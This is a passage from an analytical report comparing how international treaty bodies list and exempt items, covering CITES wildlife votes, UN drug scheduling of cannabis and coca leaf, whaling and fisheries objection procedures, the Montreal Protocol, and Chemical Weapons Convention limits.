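The committee followed the panel only on the two sea cucumber proposals. On tuna, it rejected a listing that most of the panel supported, which fits the complaint. On sharks and rays, it departed from the panel five times, always in favour of stricter control. If the panel's advice reflects the biology, then biology predicts these results badly, but the committee was sometimes stricter than the advice and sometimes more lenient.

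However, FAO is not neutral, because it works on fisheries. In 2010 it acknowledged that it and CITES interpreted the listing criteria differently, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *15th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties (CoP15)* (2010). A government that reads the criteria more cautiously than FAO does can vote for a shark listing in good faith.

Parties also disregard biology in votes on land species, where fisheries play no part. At Samarkand, Canada proposed moving the peregrine falcon from Appendix I to Appendix II. BirdLife International, which assesses birds for the Red List, said current data still pointed to the lowest category of risk worldwide. New Zealand added to the proposal a ban on commercial exports of wild birds. The committee still rejected it, by 74 votes to 61 with 7 abstentions, after the EU and others said the global data were insufficient.

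Trade interests explain the votes better when measured by the number of governments that have them than by the amount of money involved. Each party has one vote, however much tuna it buys. Japan won in 2010 because dozens of governments feared for their own fleets or feared that other tuna species might be listed next. Few governments depend on exports of shark products, and island states such as Fiji told the Samarkand meeting that living sharks and rays matter to their economies. On this reading, many of the votes to list sharks also had economic motives.

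Research on CITES voting is more useful on alliances than on motives. Zhou and colleagues find that the two-thirds rule strengthens blocs such as the EU and makes it hard for countries outside an alliance to achieve their goals. All three researchers work for Chinese state bodies, and China was on the losing side of most of the shark votes, but the Samarkand counts support their finding in one respect. Because a proposal needs two yes votes for each no, the EU's 27 votes against it offset 54 in favour. When Congo proposed removing red doussié, a Central African timber tree, from Appendix II, the vote was 49 in favour and 56 against, with 24 abstentions, and the EU probably supplied nearly half of the votes against. The bloc has much less power when it wants to add a species, as the eel result shows.

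### The producers' reply

Governments that export wildlife say that these votes hurt people who had no part in a species' decline. Namibia argued that it had protected its elephants and rhinos, that money for conservation was running out, and that it would spend income from horn and ivory on protecting the animals. Some parties described refusal as a punishment for success. The complaint has merit, because the two-thirds rule that protects a species from hasty delisting also lets a minority keep controls that are no longer needed. In Namibia's case, support fell far short of two-thirds, and the risk to other countries' elephants was a legitimate reason to vote no.

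Southern African states have tried to give livelihoods a formal place in the treaty. At Samarkand, Zimbabwe proposed an advisory subcommittee for people who live alongside wild animals and plants, and separately asked the parties to take account of human rights and food security. The parties rejected both proposals, the first because of its cost and the risk of duplicating other work, according to *CITES CoP20* in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth.

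Their argument about enforcement is stronger. To issue Appendix II permits, a country needs scientists who can assess the trade and customs officers who can identify species from fins or dried sea cucumbers. A country without them must either stop exporting or issue permits without good evidence. Indonesia, Japan and Kyrgyzstan raised the effect on small-scale fisheries in the debate on gulper sharks. New Zealand, which supports most shark listings, asked to exclude its own school sharks and one of its smoothhounds because it already managed them well. It dropped the request when other parties opposed a split listing.

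In 2019 Antigua and Barbuda introduced a paper on making marine listings work better, according to CITES's *Summary record of the seventh session for committee I* (2019). Japan supported its draft resolution. Mexico opposed it but saw some value in reviewing whether listings are effective, according to the Spanish version of the record. Such a review would help settle the argument, since a listing that leaves fishing unchanged costs exporters money without helping the species.

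Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent voting can bring controls into force faster than parties provide the money and technical help to apply them. The Samarkand meeting added 77 species to the appendices and raised the secretariat's budget by 6.98%, which roughly matches inflation.

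## Drug scheduling by an elected commission

The 53 elected members of the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which meets in Vienna each March, decide on listings under the two main UN drug treaties, whereas every party to CITES can vote on a listing. The 1961 Single Convention covers mainly opioids, cocaine and cannabis. The 1971 treaty covers hallucinogens, stimulants and sedatives, and has 184 parties, according to the United Nations' *Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (1971).

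### From notification to vote

A review starts when a party or WHO notifies the UN Secretary-General that the schedules may need a change. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then assesses the substance. WHO chooses the members for each meeting, from fields such as pharmacology, toxicology and psychiatry.

Under the 1961 convention (United Nations, 2013), a substance qualifies if it is liable to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to a drug already in Schedule I or II, or if it "is convertible into a drug". The *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* (Centre for International Law, 1971) also requires the committee to find enough evidence that abuse is, or is likely to become, a public health and social problem. Neither test sets a numerical threshold, so the committee decides largely by comparing a new substance with those already listed.

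The two treaties differ most in what the commission may do with WHO's advice.

| | 1961 convention | 1971 convention |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of WHO's advice | The commission may act only "in accordance with the recommendation" | WHO's findings settle medical and scientific matters; the commission also weighs economic, social, legal and administrative factors |
| Choices for the commission | Accept or reject | Accept, reject or choose another schedule |
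| Majority | More than half of the members voting yes or no | Two-thirds of all members, or 36 |
| Request for review | Within 90 days | Within 180 days |
| Refusal by a party | Not available | Within 180 days, but minimum controls still apply |

Abstentions make a proposal easier to pass under the 1961 rule and harder under the 1971 rule. A 1971 listing needs 36 yes votes, so 18 members can block it simply by abstaining or staying away.

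### Review and refusal

When a party asks the Economic and Social Council to review a listing decision, the other parties have 90 days to comment. The Council can then confirm, alter or reverse the decision, which stays in force during the review. Under the 1961 convention, parties can request a review only of decisions "amending any of the Schedules", so a party that wanted a change and did not get one cannot appeal.

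The 1971 convention also lets a party give notice that "exceptional circumstances" prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed substance. The party must state its reasons, and the notice exempts it from fewer obligations than an objection under CITES would. A government that refuses a Schedule II listing must still license manufacturers and traders, require prescriptions, follow the import and export rules, report statistics and punish violations. It mainly avoids the rules on record-keeping, package warnings and inspections. If it refuses a Schedule I listing, it must apply roughly the Schedule II controls instead, so its doctors could still prescribe the drug.

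### Cannabis in December 2020

In December 2020 the commission removed cannabis from Schedule IV of the 1961 convention by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. Schedule IV lists the Schedule I drugs that WHO considers particularly liable to abuse and without substantial therapeutic advantages to offset that. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so the limits on producing, trading and using it remained. The change had little direct legal effect, because Schedule IV requires special measures or a ban only where a government itself thinks them necessary.

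The proposal passed with 27 of the 52 votes that counted, the smallest possible majority. If one supporter had voted no, the tie would have defeated it. Under the 1971 rule, it would have fallen nine votes short.

The commission rejected WHO's other recommendations on cannabis. One would have added a note that international control does not cover preparations consisting mainly of cannabidiol, which is not intoxicating, and containing almost no THC, which is. The United States supported the Schedule IV change but not the cannabidiol note. The *U.S. Explanation of Vote on Changes in the Scope of Control* says that members had spent two years considering social, economic, administrative and legal factors. Only the 1971 convention tells the commission to weigh such factors, but in practice members also treat them as grounds for rejecting a recommendation under the 1961 convention.

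### The votes of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the commission accepted all six of WHO's scheduling recommendations, according to WHO (2025). It added four nitazenes, synthetic opioids that can be stronger than fentanyl, to Schedule I of the 1961 convention. The commission has been listing nitazenes individually. It also added hexahydrocannabinol (HHC), a relative of THC that manufacturers usually make from cannabidiol, to Schedule II of the 1971 convention, and the muscle relaxant carisoprodol to Schedule IV.

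The United States abstained on HHC and carisoprodol. It said it was "unable to vote" on them and gave no reason, but added that it already controlled both, according to Marijuana Moment's *UN Drug Commission Votes To Ban Previously Uncontrolled Marijuana Compound*. The delegate may have had no instructions, since the new administration had been in office for less than two months. The FDA's *International Drug Scheduling* (2026) says that before a vote under the 1971 convention, the US health department must invite public comment and then send the American delegate a binding recommendation. Its advice on votes under the 1961 convention is not binding, and HHC and carisoprodol were the only two proposals that year under the 1971 convention.

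The abstention did not affect the result. Mondaq's *HHC added to Schedule II of the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances* gives 49 votes for HHC, while Marijuana Moment lists 48 supporters. The list includes all 13 EU states then on the commission, for which the Council of the EU had prepared a common position. Without them the proposal would have had 35 or 36 votes, so the EU could probably have blocked it by abstaining.

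In March 2026 the commission added two more nitazenes and a synthetic cannabinoid. The counts come from a machine transcript of the meeting published by the United Nations (2026):

- N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene, Schedule I of the 1961 convention: 48 in favour and none against, with Qatar abstaining.
- N-desethyl etonitazene, Schedule I of the 1961 convention: 49 in favour, none against.
- MDMB-FUBINACA, Schedule II of the 1971 convention: 49 in favour, none against.

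The committee had no controlled studies of dependence in animals or humans for any of the three substances. It inferred the risk from how they act on the brain and from their similarity to listed drugs. It also had reports of poisonings and deaths, including at least three deaths involving N-desethyl etonitazene. None of the substances has a known medical use, so a mistaken listing would not have deprived patients of a treatment.

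These votes were much less divisive than the rest of the commission's work. According to *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by IDPC, a network of drug-policy organisations, members had to vote on every resolution in both years, after decades of adopting them by consensus. In 2025 the United States, which had announced its withdrawal from WHO, called for votes partly because resolutions mentioned the organisation. A year later it voted for all three of WHO's proposed listings.

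### The coca leaf review

People in the Andes have chewed coca leaves and drunk them as tea for thousands of years. The leaf contains cocaine, usually well under 1% of its dry weight. WHO's experts discussed coca chewing in 1952 and 1954 and concluded that it was a form of addiction. The 1961 convention placed the leaf in Schedule I, and in 1992 the committee found that listing appropriate because cocaine is easy to extract from the leaf.

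Bolivia, with Colombia's support, asked WHO for a full review in 2023. Four teams of academics spent more than a year reviewing the scientific literature, according to Jelsma and Walsh in *Coca Chronicles*, a series from the Transnational Institute (TNI) and the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), which have both long campaigned for drug policy reform. The teams found no evidence of clinically meaningful harm to public health and no significant potential for dependence or abuse. They considered the evidence of medical benefit promising but preliminary.

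The expert committee's own account, which the FDA reproduces, is a little less favourable to coca leaf. In a study of more than 1,300 people who had chewed coca, 2.3% met the criteria for dependence. Cocaine levels in the blood after chewing can overlap with those after inhaling or injecting the drug. But the committee knew of no fatal overdose from traditional use and agreed that chewing the leaf and drinking coca tea do not appear to pose a particularly serious risk.

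The committee nevertheless recommended in October 2025 that coca leaf stay in Schedule I, mainly because of its convertibility into cocaine. WHO's guidance calls a substance convertible if the process is easy enough, and the yield high enough, to make it "practicable and profitable for a clandestine manufacturer" to turn it into a controlled drug. By the committee's estimates, a hectare of coca produces about 4.2 tons of fresh leaves a year, enough for roughly 5 kilograms of cocaine, and the process needs no special expertise or equipment.

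The committee also pointed to the growth of the cocaine market, with production up 34% in 2023, and said that reducing or removing the controls in that context "could pose an especially serious risk to public health". It recognised the leaf's importance to Indigenous peoples and noted that some countries' laws exempt traditional use.

#### The criticism from TNI and WOLA

Martin Jelsma of TNI and John Walsh of WOLA argue that the committee misread the word "convertible". They say it refers to precursors, chemicals that manufacturers turn into drugs by altering their molecules. Cocaine is already present in the leaf, and the review described its removal as "solvent extraction", which leaves the molecule unchanged. They add that the committee had never recommended listing a plant on the grounds of convertibility, including when it reviewed khat, kratom, cannabis and poppy straw.

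The argument from consistency is a good one, since many plants contain a controlled drug that a chemist could extract. But the committee had already defended the coca listing on much the same ground in 1992. The guidance also covers how easy, productive and profitable extraction is, and for leaves near the fields it is almost certainly all three. A UN official put world cocaine production in 2023 at 3,708 tons, according to the CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025), notes that non-governmental observers took at the meeting.

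Jelsma and Walsh also dispute that taking coca leaf off the schedules would weaken controls on cocaine. Separate articles of the 1961 convention regulate coca growing, and cocaine would stay in Schedule I. They calculate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 coca tea bags to extract a kilogram of cocaine. The tea bags would cost almost $90,000 in Colombia, while a kilogram of cocaine sells wholesale for around $20,000 in Europe.

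This answers the fear about tea bags but not the fear about bulk shipments of leaves. Jelsma and Walsh say that the controls on international trade would remain, but this is less certain than their point about cultivation. The convention requires import certificates and export authorisations for "drugs", which it defines as substances in Schedule I or II. Neither they nor the committee worked out which trade rules would still apply, a significant omission by the committee because its second argument depended on the answer.

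They also complain about who took part. WHO chose 14 experts for the October meeting and excluded anyone from the Andean region or with previous expertise on coca, on the ground that they might have preconceived opinions. It also refused requests to include someone with Indigenous expertise or an observer from the UN human rights office, although observers from the UN's drug control agencies attended as usual. When governments later asked about the legal basis for the committee's reading of convertibility, WHO answered that these observers and its own legal department had advised the members. In the Stockholm Convention's review committee, by contrast, manufacturers and Arctic Indigenous organisations can both speak.

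Excluding people with a stake in the result is a reasonable precaution against bias, but it is harder to justify when agencies that enforce drug control are present and giving legal advice.

#### Why the commission did not vote

Governments responded to the recommendation in December 2025. Colombia called the term "convertibility" technically inaccurate, and Bolivia said the committee was holding a plant responsible for what happens in clandestine laboratories. Peru, which also has a tradition of coca chewing, welcomed the recommendation because it expected that removing coca leaf from the schedules would divert more of it to cocaine producers. Argentina said removal would have set a bad precedent for other drugs. The United States argued that most traditional uses are medical or industrial and so already legitimate under the convention.

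None of them could put the question to a vote, because the commission may move a drug between schedules or delete it only in accordance with a WHO recommendation, and WHO had recommended no change. In March 2026 the chair told members that no scheduling action was foreseen. Bolivia could not ask the Economic and Social Council for a review either, because the commission had not amended a schedule.

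WHO (2026) later wrote that the commission had "confirmed" the need to keep coca leaf in Schedule I, although according to the same announcement no vote was required. Ghana told the March meeting that retention affirmed a "continued international consensus", but governments had openly disagreed on the question three months earlier and nobody had voted on it.

### Adding drugs and removing them

WHO's expert committee can keep a substance off the schedules as well as on them. Jelsma and Walsh credit it with preventing the listing of ketamine, an anaesthetic that many hospitals rely on. Nigeria and Kenya want international control of the painkiller tramadol, which traffickers sell in West Africa in very high doses, but at the March 2026 meeting they could only ask WHO to assess it. For a government that wants a change, the committee matters more than the commission, because a proposal the commission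 rejects at least gets a public vote.

Each treaty requires the same majority to add or remove a drug, but the committee has treated evidence differently in the two cases. It recommended adding the new nitazenes without any controlled studies of dependence, because they resembled opioids already listed. Despite little evidence of harm from coca leaf, it did not recommend removal and noted that the evidence of medical benefit was not robust.

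Listing can also make that evidence harder to collect. A campaigner told the March 2026 meeting that researchers cannot build a case for coca while it is under strict control. This is an overstatement, because the treaties allow scientific research, but the US government said in 2020 that cannabis's Schedule IV status may have deterred researchers.

Reviews of old entries are also rare. More than 30 years passed between the committee's two discussions of coca, and neither treaty's listing procedure requires the committee to review a substance again after a set period. Meanwhile, according to the UN official's count in December 2025, the commission has put 89 new psychoactive substances under control in just over a decade.

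There is a sensible reason to treat listing and removal differently. Wrongly listing an obscure opioid with no medical use harms hardly anyone, whereas wrongly removing one could let traffickers sell it openly until the commission listed it again. The reason is weaker for coca leaf, because listing it also harms people. Jelsma and Walsh report that Andean migrants in Europe face prosecution for bringing coca products with them.

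Governments that oppose a removal also have a protection that opponents of a listing lack, because both treaties allow a party to apply stricter controls at home than the treaty requires. No country had to relax its cannabis laws after the 2020 vote, for example. But a government cannot on its own require its neighbours to keep their controls, so Peru's concern about diversion to cocaine producers is harder to answer than a concern about use at home.

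The commission has since set up a panel of 19 independent experts to recommend improvements to the drug control system. The panel's report is due for discussion in 2027. Jelsma and Walsh want the panel to examine how the treaties distinguish between plants, the drugs extracted from them and chemical precursors. TNI's *Coca review denouement* (2026), a written statement to the commission, makes the same request.

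## Opting out of a listing: whaling, fisheries and wildlife treaties

Under the 1946 whaling convention, a government that objects in time is not bound by the new rule, whereas one that refuses a listing under the 1971 drug treaty must still apply minimum controls. Governments accept majority voting on whaling because they can refuse a result they dislike, and the majority tolerates a few objectors to get a rule that binds everyone else. How well this works depends on who objects, and in whaling and fishing it is usually the countries with the largest fleets.

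### Article V of the whaling convention

The International Whaling Commission needs three-fourths of the members voting to change the convention's Schedule, but only a simple majority for other decisions, under the text in the Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). After a change to the Schedule, Article V gives governments time to object:

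1. The commission notifies every government of the change. If nobody objects within 90 days, it binds them all.
2. If any government objects in that time, the change waits another 90 days for everyone.
3. Other governments may now object as well. Each late objection gives the rest at least 30 days from its receipt to respond.
4. The change then binds every government that has not objected. An objector stays free until it withdraws its objection.

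The extra time lets a whaling country reconsider when a rival objects, because it might accept a lower catch limit only if its rivals do too. In 1951 Australia objected to one rule on sperm whales. The other changes from that year took effect on 18 November, but the sperm whale rule did not take effect for any member until 20 February 1952, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention*.

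An objector does not have to give reasons or offer a substitute measure, and its objection never expires. But the three-fourths rule protects whaling countries less than it seems to. Any government can join the convention by written notice, whether or not it has ever hunted whales, so either side can recruit members to vote with it. The commission had 24 members in 1980, and 37 governments took part in its most important vote two years later.

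### The 1982 moratorium

A 1980 proposal to ban killing sperm whales received 14 votes in favour and 6 against, with 4 abstentions, according to NZPA-Reuter's *I.W.C. rejects bid to ban sperm-whale hunt*. It needed 15 votes in favour to pass. By 23 July 1982 the commission had enough new members to adopt a moratorium on all commercial whaling, which passed in Brighton by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* lists the seven opponents as Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil. The moratorium would have failed if two of the five abstaining governments had voted no.

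The measure set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season at sea and the 1986 season on the coasts. It also committed the commission to assess the effects by 1990 and to "consider modification" of the ban. It has no end date, so the limits stay at zero until three-fourths of those voting agree to change them. Governments that wanted to end the ban lost by 29 votes to 23 in 2005, according to CBS News' *Commercial Whaling Ban Upheld*, and even 29 votes in their favor would have fallen short of three-fourths.

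At the commission's meeting in Hobart in 2026, Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales. Alberts (2026) reports in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* that Grenada withdrew it on the last day. A resolution needs only a simple majority, but it cannot change the Schedule.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the whaling moratorium in time, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The Schedule*. The moratorium took effect for all other members on 3 February 1983. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against it but did not object, so it bound them too.

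### Pressure on the objectors

Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983. Japan withdrew its own later, mainly because of two American laws. Under the Pelly Amendment, the US Secretary of Commerce could certify that a country was undermining a fishery conservation programme, and the president could then restrict trade with it. The Packwood Amendment made sanctions compulsory in whaling cases, and a certified country lost at least half of its fishing allocation in American waters. Japan's allocation was worth far more to it than whaling.

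In 1984 Japan promised to end commercial whaling by 1988, and the US Secretary of Commerce agreed not to certify it, which would have triggered sanctions. Conservation groups sued to force immediate sanctions, and two lower courts ruled for them. The US Supreme Court reversed those rulings by five votes to four in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986), holding that the Secretary could reasonably prefer a firm promise to the uncertain effect of sanctions. Japan's withdrawal of its objection took effect in stages between May 1987 and April 1988.

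Japanese industry groups had argued that punishing a country for a valid objection broke international law. In *American Cetacean Society v. Baldrige* (1986), the appeals court rejected this in a footnote because nothing in the convention forbids members to put pressure on an objector. That is a fair reading of the text, but it makes the right to opt out less valuable to a government that depends on a powerful member's market or fishing grounds.

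The same pressure did not work on Norway. The United States certified Norway in 1993, when the country resumed commercial whaling under its objection, but President Clinton imposed no sanctions. Norway had killed about 2,000 minke whales a year before the moratorium, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. It killed 157 in 1993 and 763 in 2014, its peak year since resuming. Russia inherited the Soviet objection and has never withdrawn it, but does not hunt whales commercially.

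After Japan gave up its objection, it kept whaling under Article VIII of the convention, which lets a government license its own nationals to kill whales for research. In 2001 it planned to take about 400 minke whales from the Antarctic and 160 whales of three species from the North Pacific, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2001 Annual Meeting*. The commission could only ask Japan not to. Australia challenged the Antarctic programme at the International Court of Justice and won in 2014, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026).

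### Iceland's return and Japan's exit

Iceland did not object to the moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, when it had the chance, and it left the whaling convention in 1992. In June 2001 it applied to rejoin with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. The International Whaling Commission voted by 19 to 18 that it had the power to judge the reservation, and then refused it by 19 votes to none. Sixteen members took no part in the second vote because they considered it illegal. Iceland could attend only as an observer.

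Iceland tried again in October 2002, this time promising not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while negotiations on a new management scheme were making progress. The members accepted Iceland by 19 votes to 18, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting*. Eighteen governments later objected to the reservation. Sweden's objection, in the Dutch Treaty Database, states that the convention applies between the two countries without Iceland benefiting from its reservation. Sweden therefore considers Iceland bound by the moratorium. Iceland disagrees, and no court has settled the question.

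Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. It had left the whaling convention and rejoined with a reservation, which in effect reopened the deadline for objecting that had passed in 1983. The Stockholm Convention and the Montreal Protocol prevent this by forbidding any reservations to the treaty.

Iceland's whalers had caught 80 of their quota of 150 fin whales by 9 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026). The government plans to submit a bill for a permanent whaling ban in February 2027. If parliament passes it, Norway will be the only member of the International Whaling Commission still whaling commercially.

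Japan could not object again, because the deadline had long passed. In September 2018 it proposed a way to set catch limits for abundant species. The proposal needed a three-fourths majority and lost by 41 votes to 27, with 2 abstentions, according to One Green Planet. Japan announced its withdrawal on 26 December, six days before the annual deadline for notice, and left on 30 June 2019. In *Whaling in Japan*, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs blames members who focus only on protecting whales, although the convention also provides for "the orderly development of the whaling industry". The government also cited the commission's failure to carry out the review due by 1990, according to the Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research.

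Japan's argument about the review had merit, but the moratorium's text required members only to consider other catch limits, and they were free to keep the limit at zero.

After leaving the convention, Japan stopped whaling in the Antarctic and confined its hunt to its own waters. It told the commission's scientists that it would take only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, which the scientists had assessed as abundant, according to the *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020). The document list in the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* shows that by 2024 Japan had also calculated a catch limit for fin whales. Norway kept its objection and stayed a member, so it can still vote against stricter rules. In 2024 the commission voted 37 to 12 to adopt a resolution supporting the moratorium, with Norway against and Japan without a vote, according to the Environmental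 Investigation Agency's *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*.

### The Greenland halibut dispute of 1995

Fisheries bodies adopted the objection procedure used in whaling. In the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which manages fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, a member could object to a quota within 60 days and set its own. After Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the Community repeatedly objected and set its own quotas.

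For 1995 the members limited the catch of Greenland halibut to 27,000 tonnes. They then voted narrowly to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400, although Spanish and Portuguese boats had recently taken most of the catch. The EU objected on 3 March and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes, 69% of the limit. If the EU and every other member had caught their full quotas, the catch would have reached 42,230 tonnes, 56% above the limit.

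On 9 March Canadian officers fired warning shots at the Spanish trawler *Estai* in international waters, boarded it and took it to Newfoundland. The EU had used a treaty right, whereas Canada had arrested a foreign ship under its own law. Spain sued at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

Canada and the EU settled in April 1995. Canada dropped its case against the *Estai*, and the EU accepted observers on all vessels, so Canada got the monitoring it wanted by breaking the rules. The EU's objection also brought it a larger share of the halibut. Canada's frustration was understandable, because any catch a holdout takes above its share comes from a stock that the other members are fishing less to protect.

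### Later limits on objections

Since then, governments have attached conditions to the right to object. The table compares the rules in force, with CITES for contrast.

| Body | Majority | Time to object | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Whaling Commission | Three-fourths of members voting | 90 days, longer for others if one objects | None |
| CITES | Two-thirds present and voting | 90 days | None, but others treat the objector as a non-party for that species |
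| NAFO, since 2017 | Consensus, then two-thirds | 60 days | State grounds and alternative measures; a panel may review them |
| South Pacific fisheries body | Consensus, then three-fourths | 60 days | State grounds and adopt equivalent measures; a panel reviews them |
| Indian Ocean Tuna Commission | Two-thirds present and voting | 120 days, longer for others if one objects | None; if more than a third of members object, the measure binds nobody |

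NAFO's members agreed on their amendments in 2007, but ratification took until 2017. An objector must now say that a measure either conflicts with the convention or unjustifiably discriminates against the objector, and must declare what it will do instead.

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, whose convention took effect in 2012, has stricter rules. The grounds for objecting are similar, but the objector's alternative must be equivalent in effect to the measure it rejects, and a panel of independent experts reviews every objection. If the panel finds the objection unjustified, the member must apply the measure or start formal dispute settlement.

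Russia tested this in 2013. The commission had shared out the jack mackerel catch according to what each member caught in 2010, and it gave Russia nothing because it doubted Russia's figures. Russia objected and awarded itself a quota. In under three months, the panel found that excluding Russia was unjustified discrimination, but that adding Russia's own quota to everyone else's was not equivalent to the original limit. It recommended that Russia fish only what the other members would leave uncaught. In 2018 Ecuador objected to its share of the same fish, and a panel rejected its complaint.

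These are only two cases, and the quotas at stake were small, but the 1995 halibut dispute would probably have gone better under such a rule. The EU could have argued that its share ignored its recent catches, but its claim to 69% of the limit, with no cut elsewhere, would have failed the equivalence test.

The Indian Ocean rule helps objectors instead of restraining them. In February 2023 the tuna commission voted to restrict drifting fish-aggregating devices, rafts that attract tuna and make them easy to net in bulk. Indonesia and other coastal states sponsored the measure, which included a 72-day annual closure. The EU, whose French and Spanish fleets depend on the devices, objected, and other members followed. By August more than a third of the commission's roughly 30 members had objected, so the measure no longer bound the governments that had voted for it.

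Members who fail to block a measure in the meeting can try again afterwards, and governments that abstained or stayed away can join them. The rule does protect coastal states from having to restrain their own fleets while a large group fishes freely. In May 2024 the commission adopted a weaker measure by consensus, which lowers the number of devices per vessel in steps and has no closure.

### CITES reservations

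When a party enters a reservation to a CITES listing, the other parties treat it as a state outside the treaty for trade in that species. The reservation is of limited use for an Appendix I species, because parties without one must still refuse commercial imports from any country. The reserving state can therefore sell only to non-parties or to other parties with a reservation on the same species.

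Norway, Iceland and Japan all hold CITES reservations on the whale species they trade, so they can lawfully sell whale meat to one another. Norwegian whalers exported more than 230 tonnes of whale products this way over 15 years, according to the Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group. This trade is small, and the institute says Norway sells almost all its catch at home. The CITES listing shut off nearly every foreign market, so it has probably limited Norwegian whaling more than the moratorium, which does not bind Norway.

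A reservation also frees a state from the CITES rules on landing animals caught on the high seas. Japan had no reservation on sei whales in the North Pacific, where its research ships hunted them. In October 2018 a CITES committee found that Japan was breaking the treaty by landing the meat for mainly commercial purposes. Less than three months later Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention and hunt only in its own waters, where a catch involves no international trade.

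The parties to CITES have tried to narrow the loophole with a resolution recommending that a state with a reservation on an Appendix I species still apply the Appendix II permit rules to it. Japan has also entered reservations on several sharks, including all five species listed in 2013.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot opt out when the parties collectively tighten the limits on a gas already in its annexes. Such a change, called an adjustment, takes effect six months after the official notice, without ratification. If the parties vote, an adjustment needs separate majorities among developing countries and among the others, so neither group can outvote the other.

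The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main gases that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 an adjustment changed the target to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 another moved the date to 1996. Governments that had agreed to a 50% cut were under a near-total ban within a decade, without having ratified the new limits. In 2007 the parties brought forward developing countries' phase-out of the main CFC substitutes by ten years.

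The parties adopted all these changes by consensus, so they have never had to impose one on an outvoted party. Agreement was easier because chemical companies had developed alternatives and, from the early 1990s, a fund paid developing countries' agreed costs. The treaty also bans trade in the controlled gases with states outside it, which makes leaving expensive. A party with a particular difficulty can ask for an exemption, as many farming countries did for the fumigant methyl bromide. An exemption covers one use, needs the other parties' approval and can end, whereas a whaling objection covers the whole rule for as long as the objector likes.

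### Whether opt-outs weaken a list

The case against opt-outs is that a rule can bind dozens of governments that have no fleet but not the few it was written for. Japan and the Soviet Union were the two leading whaling nations in 1982, according to Reuters (1982), and both objected. In 1995 the EU, which had the largest recent catch of halibut, refused its quota.

Without a right to object, the objecting governments could have left the whaling convention instead, with as little as six months' notice. The commission would then have lost their catch data and any influence over them. Keeping them in also gave other members a chance to change their minds, and Japan and Peru both withdrew their objections within six years.

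The catch figures are moderately encouraging. Japan, Norway and Iceland killed more than 44,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). That total covers whaling under objection, reservation and research permits, as well as Japan's hunt since it left the International Whaling Commission. It averages about 1,160 a year for all three countries, compared with about 2,000 a year for Norway alone before the moratorium. Whaling continued under the opt-outs, but on a much smaller scale. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because whales were scarce and consumers were losing interest in the meat.

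It is less clear that an opt-out persuades opponents to let a measure pass. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay have sought a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic since the late 1990s. Any whaling country could object to it and lose nothing, yet its opponents have always blocked it. In 2024 it won 40 votes to 14, with 3 abstentions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IWC Member States Block Plans to Restart Commercial Whaling*. It would have passed if one opponent had abstained. It failed again in Hobart in 2026, four votes short, with supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg absent, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026). None of the commercial whaling countries hunts in the South Atlantic. Norway says that whales must remain usable in principle, which suggests that it votes against the sanctuary to avoid a precedent, and a right to object would not prevent one.

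An opt-out achieves even less without majority voting. The commission that manages fishing around Antarctica must adopt measures by consensus, and members then have 90 days to refuse them. Its 2026 meeting ended without a new marine protected area, according to a statement by campaign groups in The Ritz Herald's *Antarctic Commission Ends Hobart Meeting Without New Marine Protected Areas* (2026). It last agreed on one a decade ago. If three-fourths of the members could adopt an area and the others could opt out, most of the fleets would probably be under stricter limits by now. However, a member with a large krill fishery could ignore those limits.

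The South Pacific rule is the best answer so far to that problem, because a country that objects can challenge its share of the burden but must still match the protection the others provide. The rule works better for quotas than for bans, because a panel can work out an alternative equivalent to a catch limit, but no catch above zero is equivalent to a ban.

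## Exemptions for permitted uses

Most lists regulate uses as well as items, because governments want to keep some uses of almost everything they list. Defence laboratories need nerve agents to test gas masks, and hospitals need morphine. The Chemical Weapons Convention names the purposes it allows and caps the quantities. The 1961 drug convention requires governments to estimate their medical needs in advance. The Stockholm Convention grants exemptions that expire. The parties to the Montreal Protocol approved tonnages of the fumigant methyl bromide year by year.

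### Purposes and caps for Schedule 1 chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention narrows the permitted purposes for Schedule 1 chemicals to research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection, so no company can make them as industrial ingredients.

Each party may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total and acquire at most one tonne a year. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons after it joined, so a tonne is of little use to an army. It could still be used to murder many people, since a tonne of the nerve agent VX contains 100 million lethal doses if 10 milligrams on the skin can kill a person.

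The convention also limits where governments can make these chemicals:

- Each country may have a "single small-scale facility", with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres and no more than 500 litres in total, not counting vessels of 5 litres or less.
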